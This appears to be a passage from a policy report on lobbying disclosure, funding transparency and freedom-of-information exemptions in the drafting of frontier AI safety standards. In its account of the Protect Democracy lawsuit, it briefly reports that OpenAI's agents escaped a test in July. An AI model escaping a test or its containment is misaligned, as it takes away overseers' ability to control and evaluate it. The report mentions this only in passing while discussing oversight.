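Each mismatch between the two lists raises a specific question. If Larkfield reports a call on 9 June that isn't in the log, the official may have forgotten it, or the company may have spoken to someone the rule doesn't cover. If the log shows a meeting that Larkfield never reported, the company may have broken the rule or may fall below a registration threshold. The comparison works only if both lists give the date, the organisation and the official, so American quarterly reports are almost useless for this purpose.

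The two lists also allow a rough estimate of how many contacts appear on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If *A* is the number of contacts on one list, *B* the number on the other and *M* the number on both, the estimated total *N* is:

*N* = *A* × *B* / *M* = 40 × 50 / 32 = 62.5

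Officials logged 32 of the 50 contacts that lobbyists reported, or 64%. If they logged 64% of all contacts, their 40 entries imply a total of 62.5, and four or five contacts would be missing from both lists. The true total could be as high as about 68 through chance alone.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a contact's presence on one list makes it no more or less likely to be on the other. This is probably false for lobbying. Both sides tend to record a formal meeting, because it has an invitation, an agenda and several witnesses, but they may both leave out a quick call to a friend in the ministry. The next table shows a case in which officials and lobbyists actually had 100 contacts, yet the lists are the same as before.

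| | Actual contacts | Logged by officials | Reported by lobbyists | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal meetings | 40 | 34 | 36 | 30.6 |
| Informal calls | 60 | 6 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 50 | 32 |

The formula still gives 62.5, so it misses more than a third of the contacts, nearly all of them informal calls. Analysing meetings and calls separately would correct the error in this example, but the estimate for calls would be very unreliable because it would rest on only one or two matches.

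Clerical mistakes, by contrast, raise the estimate. If four of the 32 matches were missed because of wrong dates, *M* would fall to 28 and the estimate would rise to about 71. This is a realistic problem, since the Canadian checks found 18 wrong dates and 59 wrong names or job titles. With careful matching, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. Officials should also write their log before they see the lobbyists' reports, because if they copy from the reports, the two lists will agree almost perfectly even if both are incomplete.

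### Germany's footprint duty

Even a complete list of contacts doesn't show how those contacts changed a text. The Bundesregierung's *Änderung der Gemeinsamen Geschäftsordnung der Bundesministerien* (2024) amended the German ministries' joint rules of procedure. Since 1 June 2024, ministries have had to state in the explanatory notes to every bill and regulation they draft how far lobbyists and hired third parties contributed "materially" to the content. Germans call this the executive footprint. It is a kind of legislative footprint, a published account of which outside parties influenced a legal text and how.

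The same amendment requires ministries to attach a table comparing the current law with the proposed changes. Comparing the first draft with the final bill would be more useful for tracing influence, because it would show which words changed after lobbyists had read the draft.

Most ministries have done very little to carry out the duty. After the duty's first year, an alliance that includes industry associations and campaign groups found that only four of 120 bills named the lobbyists concerned, and three-quarters didn't mention the footprint (Allianz für Lobbytransparenz's *Alibi-Fußspur statt echtem exekutiven Fußabdruck* (2025)). In a question to the government, Green members of parliament cited a later count in which only 13 of the new government's 91 bills gave any details about lobbyists' influence (Polat, Mihalic and colleagues (2025), in *Exekutiver Fußabdruck*).

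The word "materially" is part of the problem, because the ministry that drafts a bill also judges which contributions were material. If the notes leave out the footprint, a reader can't tell whether lobbyists had little influence or the ministry ignored the rule. The Greens asked what the government could do about a ministry that didn't comply, and whether dropping the threshold would help. The duty was still only an internal rule in July 2026, when LobbyControl's *Reform und gesetzliche Verankerung der Regelung zum exekutiven Fußabdruck* (2026) called for a workable version to be written into law.

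A few footprints show what the duty can achieve. Lange, Siever and Loeckel (2026) collected some of the better ones for three campaign groups in *Zusammenstellung “Exekutiver Fußabdruck”*. According to the notes in a bill on protected place names for products, the ministry raised a maximum fine from €20,000 to €50,000 at the trademark association's suggestion because the offences had previously been crimes. Lobbying by two trade associations led to a temporary exemption for butchers in a bill against undeclared work, according to the notes in that bill.

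This is far better evidence of influence than a meeting followed by an edit, because the ministry says why it made the change. But a ministry can choose which influences to admit. The notes to one energy bill named only the four companies that run Germany's high-voltage grid. Lange and colleagues doubted that only these companies had influenced a bill meant to strengthen consumer protection.

They look for four things in a good footprint: the exact change, the lobbyist behind it, officials' reasons for accepting it, and who was involved before the first draft. None of their examples had all four. For Larkfield, a good footprint would cite the retesting clause, name the company, and include officials' reasons for accepting an exemption for small updates. It would also mention any talks before drafting began.

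### A registered paper on the EU code

Germany's lobby register provides evidence of lobbying without relying on ministries to report it. Lobbyists must publish their position papers and name the specific projects they are trying to influence. LobbyControl welcomed the latter requirement. One entry lists papers sent in May and November 2024 and January 2025, with the ministries and parliamentary groups that received them. Readers can therefore see what a lobbyist asked for, when and of whom, without filing a freedom of information request.

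The register also holds *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a short paper on the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. It dates from between the code's second draft, in December 2024, and its third, in March 2025. It names no author, so readers need the register entry to find out who submitted it. The paper argues that the draft went well beyond the AI Act. It asks that providers state a model's size in bands instead of giving an exact number of parameters, and that they have to make only "reasonable efforts" to respect copyright holders' opt-outs. It also asks that the code prefer independent testing to mandatory third-party risk assessments, which it says could expose intellectual property and cause bottlenecks.

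The request about third-party assessments matters most for safety. Testing shows how a model behaves under certain conditions. In a risk assessment, assessors can also consider whether the model is safe enough to release, given those results and the company's safeguards.

Despite the paper's request, the third draft still required providers of the most powerful models to obtain outside risk assessments, including model tests, before release, unless they could show that the model was safe enough. The final code of July 2025 came closer to the request. It requires outside evaluators to test the model but no longer requires them to assess the risk as a whole. Providers can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search.

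The lobbyist got part of what it asked for, but this doesn't prove that its paper had any effect. Other companies may have made the same request in the provider workshops, whose minutes the AI Office never shared, or the drafters may have decided for themselves that there were too few qualified assessors. The German register covers lobbying of the federal parliament and government, neither of which wrote the code. For the paper to have influenced the code through them, someone in parliament or government would have had to raise the point with the Commission or the drafters, and the register doesn't record that step.

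The comparison is better at ruling out claims of influence than at proving them. If the change had already appeared in the second draft, a paper written afterwards could not have caused it. If the final code had kept the full outside assessment, the lobbyist would have lost on that point, although its pressure might still have stopped the drafters from going further. Distinctive wording can strengthen the case that a lobbyist influenced the text, but "independent testing" is too common a phrase to show where the drafters got the idea.

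Comparing many papers would show more than studying one. A researcher could list every request that developers and advocacy groups made about a draft, then check which ones the next draft met. A higher success rate for developers would justify a closer look but would not prove favouritism, since one side may ask for small corrections and the other for a complete rewrite. The drafters could settle many of these questions by publishing a reason for each substantive change and the requests they received for and against it.

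## Whether developers and advocacy groups should face the same rules

Most of the rules described so far treat developers and advocacy groups alike. The FCC requires the same memo from a telephone company and a consumer group, and a British minister's return describes meetings with either in the same few words. Ireland is stricter with small campaigns than with small companies, because a campaign with one employee has to report its lobbying and a company with ten doesn't.

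Whether equal treatment is fair depends partly on whether a rule requires people to disclose their contacts or limits the contacts they may have. The arguments for treating developers differently are much stronger for limits than for disclosure.

### Three positions

Supporters of equal treatment argue that anyone who tries to change a public text should do so openly, whatever their motive. In the British summary of the University of Bath's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), researchers who monitor tobacco lobbying recommend one legally binding register for all lobbying. Every organisation, including health charities that share the researchers' aims, would have to join the register and disclose its funding before taking part in policy discussions. Equal rules are also harder to avoid, because a developer could send its argument through a friendly advocacy group if such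 groups faced lighter rules.

People who want stricter rules for developers point to their money and access. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, and argues that such sums drown out everyone else. Its remedies concern election spending, but the argument extends to meetings. Developers had their own workshops on the EU code and saw the American framework before the public did. Businesses dominate British ministers' AI meetings. In March 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined other organisations in asking OpenAI to withdraw a California ballot measure on children's use of AI, objecting to a precedent that "the companies responsible for these harms can write the rules that govern them".

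The case for giving advocacy groups lighter rules is that paperwork a company hands to its lawyers can take up much of a small charity's week, and that disclosure can expose people to retaliation. The US Supreme Court accepted the retaliation argument in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights group's membership lists. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential.

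### Tobacco: meet the industry only when necessary

Tobacco control is the best-developed model of unequal treatment. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, a treaty with more than 180 parties, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. In 2008 the parties adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which countries should follow as far as their law allows. The guidelines start from the premise that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health.

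Officials should meet the tobacco industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it. They should hold these meetings in public whenever possible and publish records of them. Governments should reject voluntary agreements with tobacco companies and any policy the companies helped to draft. Nobody employed by the industry should sit on a committee that sets tobacco policy.

Britain applies this through the Department of Health and Social Care's *Guidance for government engagement with the tobacco industry*, last updated in February 2025. It covers all officials, including those in local government. They have to agree an agenda before a meeting and keep to it, and the chair should stop the meeting if anyone breaches the rules. Departments should publish the minutes and all letters sent and received, with redactions where freedom of information law allows them. A trade body with members or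 funding from the tobacco industry counts as part of the industry, and anyone answering a consultation on tobacco policy has to declare such links. A British deputy director should therefore publish minutes of a meeting with a cigarette company, but does not have to publish even the date of a meeting with an AI developer.

Other governments differ in how they deal with the tobacco industry. The Government of Jersey tells the industry that its consultation comments won't count. The Government of Canada advises that at least two officials attend meetings, mostly listen, and post a summary or minutes online. Australia aims to allow "legitimate and necessary engagement", according to the Australian Department of Health's *Guidance for public officials on interacting with the tobacco industry* (2023).

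### What monitoring has found

The practice of Britain's tax authority, HMRC, shows that the publication rule can work for ordinary officials. HMRC (2020) lists on a public page its officials' meetings since 2012 with tobacco companies and other interested parties. It published the list for April to June 2025 on 21 July, three weeks after the quarter ended, whereas departments get three months to publish ministers' meetings. In October HMRC (2025) reissued the list to add a meeting of 9 May it had left out by mistake.

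Other departments disclose less. The University of Bath's *The UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) found meetings with the tobacco industry in several departments' records, but with only limited details instead of full minutes, and concluded that compliance "appears lacking". Britain's overall score on the index still improved, from 48 out of 100 in 2023 to 45, where a lower score is better.

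*Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) covers 100 countries, 90 of which had earlier scores. Of those 90, 46 got worse and 34 got better. Most countries have no rules for disclosing meetings with the tobacco industry, 17 years after the guidelines recommended them.

The scores need some caution because the civil society groups that award them want stricter tobacco control and rely on public information. A government that publishes more meetings can score worse because it gives the groups more to find. The Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States have the three worst scores, and none of them has joined the treaty. This may be because the treaty helps, or because countries with powerful tobacco lobbies tend not to join.

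In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying plain cigarette packaging by three years. The country's anti-corruption commission released documents showing that the members had copied justifications written by lobbyists into the bill's explanatory notes. In Malaysia, the deputy health minister told parliament that lobbying had led to the removal of a ban on selling tobacco to anyone born in 2007 or later.

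In both cases, companies kept out by a health ministry put pressure on other parts of government. Assunta found the industry working through parliaments and non-health ministries, which often knew little about Article 5.3. Developers would probably do the same if a government restricted only the team drafting an AI standard. In May 2026, developers reportedly took their objections straight to the president.

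### Why AI officials need more from the industry

The British guidance gives one example of a necessary tobacco meeting, in which officials explain the technical details of new packaging rules to companies. Officials drafting a frontier AI standard, by contrast, often need information from developers, who hold most of it. A "strictly necessary" rule would either permit most technical meetings, and so change little, or deprive officials of evidence.

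Tobacco policy also differs in its aim, which is to reduce the use of a product that kills half of its long-term users. People who draft AI safety standards normally assume that companies will keep releasing models, and try to make those releases safer. Developers have strong commercial reasons to resist particular duties, but their interests don't conflict with safety on every point, and they disagree with each other about how much regulation they want.

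A ban on voluntary agreements would also have ruled out the American framework, the September accord and Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Some critics would welcome that, since it would push governments to legislate. Until governments did so, officials could lose what access they have to the models.

Still, tobacco regulators need some facts from the industry, which they can get without private conversations. The guidelines recommend that governments require companies to report regularly on production, marketing and lobbying, and penalise false answers. An AI regulator with the power to demand information, such as the EU's AI Office, could also ask for test results in writing. As governments gain legal powers and testers of their own, they will need private meetings less, and the case for restricting developers' access will get stronger.

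The publication rules transfer much more easily. Minutes, published letters and declarations of funding are useful whether or not a conflict is irreconcilable, and officials don't first have to decide which visitors are adversaries. The University of Bath researchers want the same register for everyone and extra limits on meetings with one industry.

### What reporting costs a small group

Suppose each contact takes two hours to write up. During a 60-day drafting window, a three-person group with four contacts would spend eight hours on this, about 0.8% of its working time. A developer with 40 policy staff and 20 contacts would spend 40 hours, about 0.3% of those staff's working time. The burden is nearly three times heavier for the small group, but still light. Registration, having to file returns when there are no contacts to report, and the fear of a fine probably deter small groups more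 than the time spent on write-ups. A rule for a single standard can omit the first two requirements.

Officials could also write the record for any organisation with fewer than ten employees, which would then only have to check it. Readers would get the same information about every organisation. This help should depend on size, so that start-up developers can get it too and campaigns with tens of millions of dollars can't.

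Whistleblowers need protection as well as help with forms. Someone who tells officials that a developer has hidden a test result may still work there, and publishing their name could end their career. The tobacco guidelines recommend a protected whistleblower function in government staff rules. An AI rule would have to protect company employees too, whether they approach officials directly or through an advocacy group. The group's own requests for changes to the text can still be published in full, because that doesn't require naming the source.

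### Who pays for AI advocacy

Developers and their executives fund some advocacy groups, which makes it harder to give developers and advocacy groups separate rules. In the United States, two networks campaign on AI through non-profits and super PACs, which are committees that can raise unlimited money for elections. Leading the Future favours lighter regulation. It has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

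Anthropic (2026) restricts its $40 million to public education and policy work and bars its use in elections. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found that millions more on that side came from donors whose names aren't public.

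By late June, groups calling for stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traced $21.3 million of the two networks' spending to a single New York primary, where they fought over a candidate who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. A typical advocacy group has nothing like that budget, but these figures show that the label "advocacy group" is a poor guide to whether an organization is short of money or independent of developers.

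Money can also pass through several organisations. Build American AI, a non-profit in the Leading the Future network, doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the non-profit's director, Nathan Leamer, said OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and Leading the Future said it had never received money from OpenAI. Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds his group. If so, Brockman's personal donation to Leading the Future may have helped fund Build American AI without either denial being false. A rule that required groups to name only their direct donors would not reveal such indirect funding.

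Even a group's allies sometimes don't know who funds it. Child safety organisations told the San Francisco Standard that they hadn't known OpenAI was funding the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition when it sought their endorsement. At least two withdrew their support, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. OpenAI had openly supported the related California ballot measure, which it announced with Common Sense Media (2026) on 9 January. But if an official had met the coalition and recorded only its name, readers would have thought that parents had asked for the meeting.

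Think tanks raise the same problem. The Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI lightly, did not disclose its board, which included a donor with a stake in Nvidia, according to Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026). In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute has advised the Treasury on using AI. Bicer (2026) reports that the institute's main funder is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, and that Amazon and Microsoft also contribute.

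Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI's harms. Backing from a company's allies is a weaker tie than funding from the company itself, and donors often choose a group because it already agrees with them. In July the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) published a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate whether AI advocacy groups were properly disclosing money linked to hostile governments. The letter did not establish that any group had broken the law.

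Trade bodies are simpler, since companies pay for them and many publish their members, but it is hard to find out which member wanted a particular change. American lobbying law partly deals with this by requiring trade bodies to name in their reports any organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards their lobbying and actively helps to plan or control it. They don't have to name an organisation that they already list online as a member, unless it largely runs the lobbying. The National Association of Manufacturers challenged the rule and lost in a federal appeals court in 2009.

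### Whether a meeting record should name funders

Advocacy groups should have to disclose their funders, within limits. The EU's lobbying register has a usable threshold for non-commercial groups, which must name anyone who gives them more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their budget. For an AI standard, that threshold would miss a developer that pays 5% of a large think tank's costs. Groups should therefore disclose any funding of €10,000 or more from developers, their senior executives and their main investors, whatever its share of the budget. If a group knows that this money came through another body, it should name the original source.

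Each organisation could file a funding declaration once per standard, and every contact record would link to it. Developers would list the groups they fund that work on the standard. Readers could then compare these lists with the advocacy groups' own declarations, as they can compare lobbyists' reports with officials' logs. The names of ordinary members and small donors would stay private.

In the United States, a rule that made groups disclose only their large funders, and only when they ask officials to change a text, would be easier to defend than the California rule that the Supreme Court rejected, which covered charities whether or not they lobbied. It would be closer to the disclosure rule for people paid to lobby Congress, which the court upheld in *United States v. Harriss* (1954). A group whose donors face real threats could still seek an exemption.

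Naming funders has a drawback even where it is lawful, because opponents will use the names to dismiss arguments they haven't answered. Who paid for a test doesn't change whether its result is right, but funding matters more when officials have to take a claim on trust, such as a coalition's claim to speak for parents.

### People who move between government and developers

A record also needs to identify the people who attended. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that vetted his appointment warned it could offer "unfair access and influence" and barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic, Bicer reports. Sunak said his work would be internally focused and he would give his earnings to charity. The same committee imposed a two-year lobbying ban on Tom Tugendhat, a serving member of parliament who advises the AI company Brox.ai. British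 returns normally leave out visitors' names, so nobody can use the returns to check whether people are obeying such bans.

Some people hold posts in government and industry at the same time. In a letter about Matt Clifford, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah asked what would stop him sharing commercially valuable information from ARIA, the research agency he chairs, with Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal from particular decisions. On 10 September 2026, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as the Commission's AI envoy. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) lists his posts at Siemens, at a company that supplies power to data centres and at an investment fund with digital holdings. If Snabe met Siemens about a standard,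 a record calling him only "AI envoy" would omit the most important fact, that he chairs the company's supervisory board.

Advocacy groups have similar ties. Former members of Congress Chris Stewart and Brad Carson founded Public First Action. Carson has also led Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that organised September's letter about the American framework. A reader who sees Carson's name on a contact record should be able to see both roles, although they don't mean that Anthropic paid for the letter.

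Outside money can also pay for officials. The Horizon Institute for Public Service funds fellows who work on technology policy inside the US government. It began with support from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats and others at the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon says that it pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't screen fellows for ideology. The party split supports its claim to be non-partisan, but is little evidence of whether the fellows share their funders' view of which AI risks matter most. The public should know who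 pays the salary of any fellow who helps to draft a standard.

The record for each visitor should give their employer or client, any current public post and any government job in the past two years, which matches the length of Tugendhat's ban. For officials, the published list of the drafting team could include their recent work for developers or advocacy groups, relevant shareholdings and any outside source of pay. The tobacco guidelines also call for officials to tell their employer when they intend to take an industry job. The department should keep that information private, because publishing job talks that may not lead to a job would be unfair, but it should take the official off the work. If someone on the team later joins a developer or an advocacy group, the department should add the move to the list so that readers can review the contacts that person handled.

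## What may be withheld: security, trade secrets and candour

A complete contact record could help an attacker, reveal one developer's plans to its rivals, or stop officials from discussing ideas openly. Access laws therefore let governments withhold information on three main grounds: national security, commercial confidence, and candour, meaning the freedom of officials and outsiders to speak frankly. The US government has used all three to withhold its frontier AI framework and related records, and a lawsuit has made it give its reasons for withholding each document.

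### Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director

On 7 August 2026, six days after the drafting window closed, the non-profit Protect Democracy sent freedom of information requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to its *Complaint* (2026), it asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal authority for the scheme. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for reports of software weaknesses. It did not ask for classified information, such as the benchmarks and thresholds that the executive order makes secret.

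The cyber director's office had proposed its first freedom of information regulations only that March, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). It replied on 17 August that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days. Protect Democracy appealed the next day. The Treasury and the export-control bureau missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request. The science office said the group had to submit its request another way.

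Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September. In its motion for an injunction, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September. In its complaint, the group gave three reasons for the urgency. Legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relied on were due to expire on 30 September, so Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew them. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and each release could mean another review under rules the public had not seen. And after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July, independent evaluators could not tell whether the government's framework checked for that kind of failure.

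Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 15 September the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both programmes. None of these covers the edits that three developers reportedly sent back in July, so even if the group obtained everything it requested, the records would not show who had influenced the text.

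The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The office sent a Vaughn index with its letter, listing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Protect Democracy has posted the index online.

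| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute forbids release), 5 (privileged) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a Commerce Department letter telling AI labs which trusted partners could use an unreleased model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

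The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms. Writing on 6 November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

The index alone shows that the messages about trusted partners began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished the terms. The refusal came 84 days after the request, which was longer than the entire 60-day drafting window.

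### The three grounds in law

The main access laws are the US Freedom of Information Act, Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 and the EU's Regulation 1049/2001. All three let public bodies withhold information on grounds of security, trade secrets and candour, but they differ in whether the public interest can override those grounds.

| Ground | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
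| National security | Properly classified information; no public-interest test | Absolute for information from or about the intelligence agencies; otherwise a public-interest test | Refusal is mandatory if release would undermine public security |
| Commercial confidence | Trade secrets and confidential business information that a company supplied; no public-interest test | Trade secrets, or likely harm to commercial interests; public-interest test | Harm to commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires release |
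| Candour | Internal advice before a decision, plus privileges for the president and for lawyers' advice | Policy being formulated, or likely harm to frank advice; public-interest test | Serious harm to decision-making, and after the decision only for internal opinions; an overriding public interest can require release |

All three laws also require officials to release the parts of a document that no exemption covers. In the American case, the government said it could not reasonably separate any releasable passages from the rest.

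### National security

Some facts about frontier models are dangerous to disclose. A developer might tell officials how to get its model to find flaws in banking software, or describe a safeguard that fails under a particular prompt. A published threshold could also help an adversary. A list of trusted partners is a risk too, because a thief could use it to learn which organisations hold or can access an unreleased model. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

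These are good reasons to withhold the benchmark, and probably the partners' names until the models are released, but not the terms of the programme. In the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, likewise accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

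The D.C. Circuit (2025) described Exemption 1 as covering information that meets the criteria of Executive Order 13526, the general order on government secrets, and that officials have properly classified under that order. Judges usually defer to officials about the danger of disclosure, but they can check whether officials followed the procedure.

The order that commissioned the framework did not classify it, and in August a White House official implied that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since. Executive Order 13526 lets them classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if the agency head or another designated senior official takes part in the decision or directs it. It also forbids classifying information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment.

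The October letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is close to the order's wording for top-secret material. If the text were top secret, the company staff who saw it in August should have had security clearances. Alternatively, a few passages may refer to the classified thresholds, in which case the government could black out those passages and release the rest.

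Exemption 3 has a different basis, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical signs of an attack and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Officials could argue that giving selected partners early access to a model so they can repair their systems is a defensive measure. The law less clearly covers a framework that the government wrote itself.

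Officials tend to classify too much because they risk more by releasing a secret than by withholding a harmless document. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, cites an estimate that the government overclassifies 75% to 90% of its documents, but nobody outside government can check that range. Better evidence comes from the federal panel that hears classification appeals, which has released at least some extra material in most of the documents it has decided on. Those are mostly old documents that someone thought worth an appeal, so the result can't be applied directly to a new AI test.

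A disclosure rule could address security concerns by listing the information officials may remove: unfixed weaknesses, ways to trigger a dangerous capability, test questions, classified thresholds, and where companies keep unreleased models. The date, the participants, the clause they discussed and the change they wanted would stay public. An attacker could not learn the threshold from an entry such as "Larkfield AI asked for a higher threshold in clause 4".

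The AI Security Institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Under British law, information that GCHQ supplied, or that relates to it, is exempt from disclosure however strong the public interest in releasing it. If officials mixed such material into an ordinary contact record, they could be unable to show that they had weighed the public interest in the rest. They should keep it in a separate document from the start.

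### Commercial confidence

Developers have secrets that would lose value if competitors learned them, such as how much computing power a model needed, when it will be released, and who has agreed to buy it. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, two leading companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and early news of a failed test could affect the share price. If a scheme is voluntary, a developer that fears exposure can tell officials less.

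In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit protected from disclosure safety reports that a nuclear industry body had voluntarily given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It held that information given voluntarily is confidential if the supplier doesn't normally release it to the public, partly because companies might otherwise stop supplying it.

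The Supreme Court widened Exemption 4 further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A company no longer has to show that release would cause substantial harm to its competitive position. It only has to show that it customarily keeps the information private, at least where the government has promised secrecy. If an AI disclosure rule copied this test, what the public could see would depend largely on what developers customarily keep private. The British and EU tests are better models because they require an assessment of the harm release would do, except for trade secrets in Britain, and weigh that harm against the public interest.

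The government's most convincing Exemption 4 claim concerns the trusted partners. The government says their names come from confidential customer lists that developers gave the cyber director's office, and businesses commonly protect such lists. This justifies blacking out the names, but not withholding 46 pages in full. A message with the names removed could still show its date and which official approved the access. If even those details would identify a customer, the government could explain why for that message.

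Officials have also promised developers some secrecy. The executive order offers them "intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements" when they give the government access to a model, as quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. That promise doesn't mention developers' comments on the framework. A government that wants to publish those comments should say so before developers submit them.

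A narrow commercial exception would apply to individual passages. The developer would mark each passage it wanted to keep private, explain why, and supply a public version by the same deadline as the full one. It could never keep a requested change to the standard private, because the change would affect every other company. Protection would end when the information became public or stopped being valuable, often on the day the model was released.

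Sometimes a company's argument depends on information it wants to keep secret. If Larkfield says that retesting would delay a launch, critics need some idea of how long the delay would be, but the exact figure might reveal the launch date. A range, such as "one to two months", would usually be enough. If officials rely on a figure that the company considers too sensitive to disclose even as a range, they should say publicly that they relied on evidence outsiders can't check.

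### Candour

Officials drafting a standard need to be able to suggest a bad idea, or admit that they don't understand a test, without seeing it published a week later. Outsiders benefit from privacy too. A developer may admit that it could comply with a duty its trade association opposes, and an advocacy group may say which of its demands matters least. If both sides expect publication, they may just repeat their official positions.

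But when a company makes concessions in private, no one else learns what it would really accept. This troubled the judges in the FCC's cable television case.

American law protects officials' candour much better than lobbyists'. Exemption 5 covers papers within or between government agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers that Native American tribes had sent the department about water rights, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests in competition with others. Developers that send back a marked-up safety framework are in much the same position. Contacts with the president's close advisers may be an exception, because a separate privilege protects advice they gather for the president.

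Exemption 5 includes three privileges that the government has claimed in the Protect Democracy case. The deliberative process privilege covers advice and opinions that officials exchange before a decision. The attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice. The presidential communications privilege covers advice to the president and can protect a whole document, even after the decision.

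The case for withholding the framework as deliberative looks weak. On 3 August an official described it as complete, which would make it a decision and not advice about one. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies met officials a day later to review "the current draft". The Daily Signal likewise reported that defenders of the secrecy had said the document was still evolving. If it was still a draft, officials had shared their deliberations with the companies that would be reviewed under it, which would also weaken a claim that it was internal.

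CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that courts have treated the presidential privilege as harder to overcome than the others. In a case about a legal memo on boat strikes, a judge rejected the government's attorney-client and deliberative claims this autumn but was still considering the presidential privilege claim.

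In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), however, a federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on development aid that the White House had sent around the government for officials to carry out. She reasoned that the privilege protects advice to the president, not instructions distributed for use. Officials similarly gave companies the AI framework to use. But the draft executive order of 24 May is close to what these privileges exist to protect, because it includes a discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, days before the president signed the final version.

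The government can keep making such claims after it has lost interest in the policy a document discusses. In *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026), a Cato Institute researcher describes asking the Justice Department in November 2022 for its analysis of whether a central bank digital currency would need new legislation. The department withheld the analysis to protect candour and legal advice, and continued to do so under the next president, who opposed such a currency. The researcher's lawsuit was dismissed four years after his request.

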